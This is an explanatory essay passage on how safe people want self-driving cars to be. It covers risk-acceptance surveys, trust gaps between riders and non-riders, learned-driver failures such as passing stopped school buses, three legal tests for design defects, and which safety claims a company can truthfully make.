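The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Participants then judged a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The share of people who chose one of the last two answers fell as the risk rose, and a logarithmic curve fitted the results closely:

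A = α − β ln f

Here A is the share who accept the risk, f is how often a death occurs, and α and β are numbers that the researchers fitted separately for each kind of vehicle. They could then work backwards to find the risk that, say, half the participants would accept:

| Deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept, human-driven vehicles | 10 | 2.1 |
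| Half would accept, self-driving vehicles | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |

The ratio between the first two rows is about 4.5 in South Korea and 4.2 in China. Averaged over acceptance rates from 30 to 80%, the ratios are 5.5 and 4.7, so the researchers conclude that people want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe. The ratios for injuries are lower, at 4.0 and 2.4.

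The last row makes these figures hard to use as a target. Half the Korean participants accepted only about an eighth of the risk that human drivers already impose, yet people in South Korea travel by road every day. They may put up with a risk to get to work while still thinking it too high. Similarly, some people who reject driverless cars in a survey may use one when it is raining and a taxi is 20 minutes away.

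In the Chinese study, being four to five times as safe was only "tolerable" (Insurance Journal, 2018). A "broadly acceptable" risk would have to be a hundred times lower than today's, roughly the level of rail and commercial aviation.

Waymo reports an injury-crash rate 82% below the human benchmark, which would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. This exceeds the ratios for injuries in both countries. If most people only wanted a car to exceed a ratio like these, Waymo should have persuaded many of them, unless they don't know its record or don't believe it.

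### Why they want more than human safety

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested two possible reasons in three studies with 4,566 participants. People may think they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe to them than their own driving. Or they may trust an algorithm less than a person who performs equally well.

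In the first study, 1,745 Americans gave the lowest level of safety they would accept for a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver from a ride-hailing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%.

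A small number of terrible drivers raise the mean risk, so most drivers can be safer than the mean, but at most half can be safer than the median driver. The researchers therefore asked another 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than, and the median answer was 76%. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more from the car.

At most levels of safety, fewer people would accept a ride from a self-driving car than from an equally safe human. Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average driver. The students were also less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car, and lower trust explained this better than fear did.

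In their third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether people demand so much safety from self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. Overall, the 1,925 participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one example. Those participants rated their own driving about 12 percentage points lower and asked for less safety from human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars didn't change significantly. Overconfidence may therefore accompany the high demands without being a major cause of them.

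All these answers concern imaginary rides. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave quite differently when they can order a real one.

High safety demands could lead to more deaths by delaying the introduction of autonomous vehicles. Shariff and colleagues cite a study by RAND, a research organisation, which estimated that introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That saving depends on people using the cars and on early crashes not turning the public against them.

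### People who have ridden and people who haven't

Most Americans have never been in a driverless car, and two large surveys from early 2026 found much more confidence among those who have:

| | Pew Research Center | Arizona State University |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 5,119 | 8,567 |
| Have ridden in one | 5% | 7% |
| Comfortable, among riders | 40% | 72% |
| Comfortable, among everyone else | 5% | 21% |

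The comfort percentages differ partly because Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) counts only people who would be extremely or very comfortable. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala), the source of the Arizona figures, also counts those who would be somewhat comfortable riding alone.

The Arizona figures don't show that a ride would win over most sceptics, because people choose whether to take one, and those who already like the idea are more likely to. If riding changed nobody's mind, the figures would mean that about 20% of comfortable people had tried a driverless car, compared with 2.6% of the rest. That eightfold difference is quite possible, especially as riders also tend to be younger, richer and better educated.

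People who compare their own views before and after riding provide better evidence. In an October 2026 survey by the car-sales company Cox Automotive, 83% of riders said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). However, they were recalling their earlier views from memory, and they were still people who had chosen to ride. Cox also found that 18% of Americans had used a robotaxi (Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*), more than three times Pew's figure from February. Even allowing for rapid growth in robotaxi use, the two surveys probably reached different kinds of people.

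Comfort is also a poor guide to safety. If a car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 10,000, a passenger who takes 100 trips has only about a 1% chance of experiencing one. Most riders would therefore be pleased even with a fairly dangerous robotaxi.

The wider public's trust in self-driving cars has barely grown. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that 13% of American drivers in AAA's January 2025 survey said they would trust a self-driving car, and six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The share who would trust one was 9% a year earlier and 15% in 2022. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the sample as 888 participants and the margin of error as 4.4 percentage points, so these changes may mean little.

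Attitudes vary between countries. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a YouGov poll in which 43% of people in Singapore said they would be comfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 31% in the United States and 20% in Britain. More than 60% of British respondents expected harm to jobs, which was a greater concern than safety and one that a better crash record won't address.

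Passengers may also want conflicting things. In the Cox survey, 64% of people who had never used a robotaxi wanted robotaxis to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, while 27% of respondents thought they might be too cautious. Waymo's more assertive driving may satisfy people concerned about excessive caution, but it gives those who want significantly safer driving a reason to worry.

People outside the car don't choose it, and only 22% of Americans in the Arizona survey would be comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car. However, about one in five would be more willing to cross the road in front of one than in front of a human driver. If they act on this, some will step out because they expect the car to stop, which will make a failure to detect them more dangerous. Three in four people wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong, whether or not they had ridden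 in a driverless car, and a robotaxi without passenger controls doesn't allow this.

### Mistakes that a learner driver wouldn't make

It is natural to judge a driverless car as a driving instructor judges a learner, and to expect a machine to remember rules even better than a person. An instructor has to explain only once that a school bus with flashing red lights means stop, and the learner will then stop for other buses on other streets. The instructor can also infer knowledge from skill, because someone who can join a busy motorway in the rain almost certainly knows what a red light means.

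Both habits can mislead. A trained network learns to join motorways largely from recordings of cars joining motorways, so its skill at this is weak evidence of how it will handle school buses. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles without a human driver when they began passing stopped school buses in 2025.

Adding one correction to the hundreds of millions of examples a network was trained on would hardly change the network. Even a heavily weighted correction has no effect until engineers have retrained the network, tested it and installed the new version. A passenger who tells the car it has just made a mistake therefore can't expect the next car to avoid it.

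Written code can respond to corrections faster. Tesla's speed-camera feature, for example, responds after a driver has cancelled the slowdown for a camera twice. But the correction applies only to that camera, whereas a learner who understood the reason for it would also apply it to similar cameras.

Failures of this kind may damage trust more than their number would suggest. Shariff and colleagues describe research by Koehler and Gershoff on betrayal aversion, people's especially strong reaction when something meant to protect them causes harm. Participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire that started in a smoke alarm than for one that started in a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the second vaccine would fail to protect 100 fewer people but would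 harm one. A company that advertises its car as safer than a human driver risks the same reaction when the car hits somebody.

Shariff and colleagues treat such reactions mainly as biases that delay a useful technology, but there are also sensible reasons for them. A car that fails at something every learner knows may well have other faults that nobody has found. It may also harm different people from those it saves, and the parents of a child at a bus stop needn't accept fewer crashes at junctions as compensation. In Fraade-Blanar and colleagues' terms, stopping for a school bus is a normative expectation, so people will regard a breach as wrong, however rare.

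### Three legal tests for the same mistake

If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus and injures a child, an American court may have to decide whether the car's design was defective. To decide, the court asks a question similar to the one in the surveys. States use different tests, and some combine them.

Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family would have a simple case, because everybody expects a car to stop for a school bus. Florida's highest court endorsed this test in 2015. Under the test, a name such as "Autopilot" can be evidence of what buyers expected. The main objection is that people have no clear expectations about much of what complicated products do. For example, few could say how early a car should brake for a cyclist half hidden by a van. California's Supreme Court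 therefore ruled in 1994 that the test suits only cases where people can judge from everyday experience how safely the product should perform.

The **risk-utility test** asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost. In simplified form, the design is defective if

B < (p₁ − p₂) × L

where B is the cost of the alternative, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the harm without and with it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a rule that holds the car behind stopped buses would cost the fleet $200,000 a year in engineering work and delays. It would reduce the yearly chance of a $20 million injury from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. The expected saving is 0.018 × $20 million, or $360,000, so leaving the rule out was a defect.

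This test works well in theory, but the family has to prove the numbers. With a learned planner, the alternative design may be a different set of recordings, and the company can reply that retraining on them might have caused other crashes. The family would need experts and access to the company's data. A case over a broken arm could easily cost more than the damages.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman propose to avoid this problem by holding a "computer driver" to the negligence standard that already applies to people. If a human who drove the same way would have been negligent, the computer driver would be negligent too, and the manufacturer would pay. The court would need to examine only how the car behaved on the road. Any human who drove past the flashing lights would be at fault, so the family wouldn't have to show which recordings were missing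 or who wrote which rule.

The main objection is that a standard based on human ability may be too low for a machine. A driverless car that reacted only as quickly as an attentive human could pass the negligence test even if a better system, like the one Waymo says it had in Santa Monica, would have avoided much of the harm. The family could still sue under product liability law, but that is expensive. For ordinary crashes and broken traffic laws, though, Widen and Koopman's proposal seems the most practical of the three, because it rests on a question that a jury can answer.

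### What a company can truthfully tell its customers

A developer can't list everything a learned driver will do, because nobody has written it down. It can still replace most of the usual promises with statements that it is able to support:

| Tempting claim | Claim the company could support |
|---|---|
| "The car drives itself." | "You are the driver and must watch the road", or "Nobody needs to watch the road inside this area" |
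| "It's safer than a human." | "Up to June, our cars had this many injury crashes per million miles in these cities, against this many for average drivers. We don't yet have a figure for the latest version." |
| "It always stops for school buses." | "It stopped for all of the last 1,500. At worst, it probably misses about one in 500." |
| "It learns from your corrections." | "We may use your correction in training. The car could make the same mistake tomorrow." |
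| "We've fixed the problem." | "We've changed the software, and these are the results of our tests since then." |

Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies should emphasize safety less when they promote autonomous vehicles, because extreme promises persuade few people and make each crash feel like a betrayal. That may be good advice for advertising, but when a customer asks about safety, the company should still disclose the figures and any known faults it hasn't yet repaired.

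A company can make stronger promises about limits it has written in code. For example, it could state that the car will never choose a speed above the limit stored in its map. To be accurate, it would have to add that the map may be wrong.
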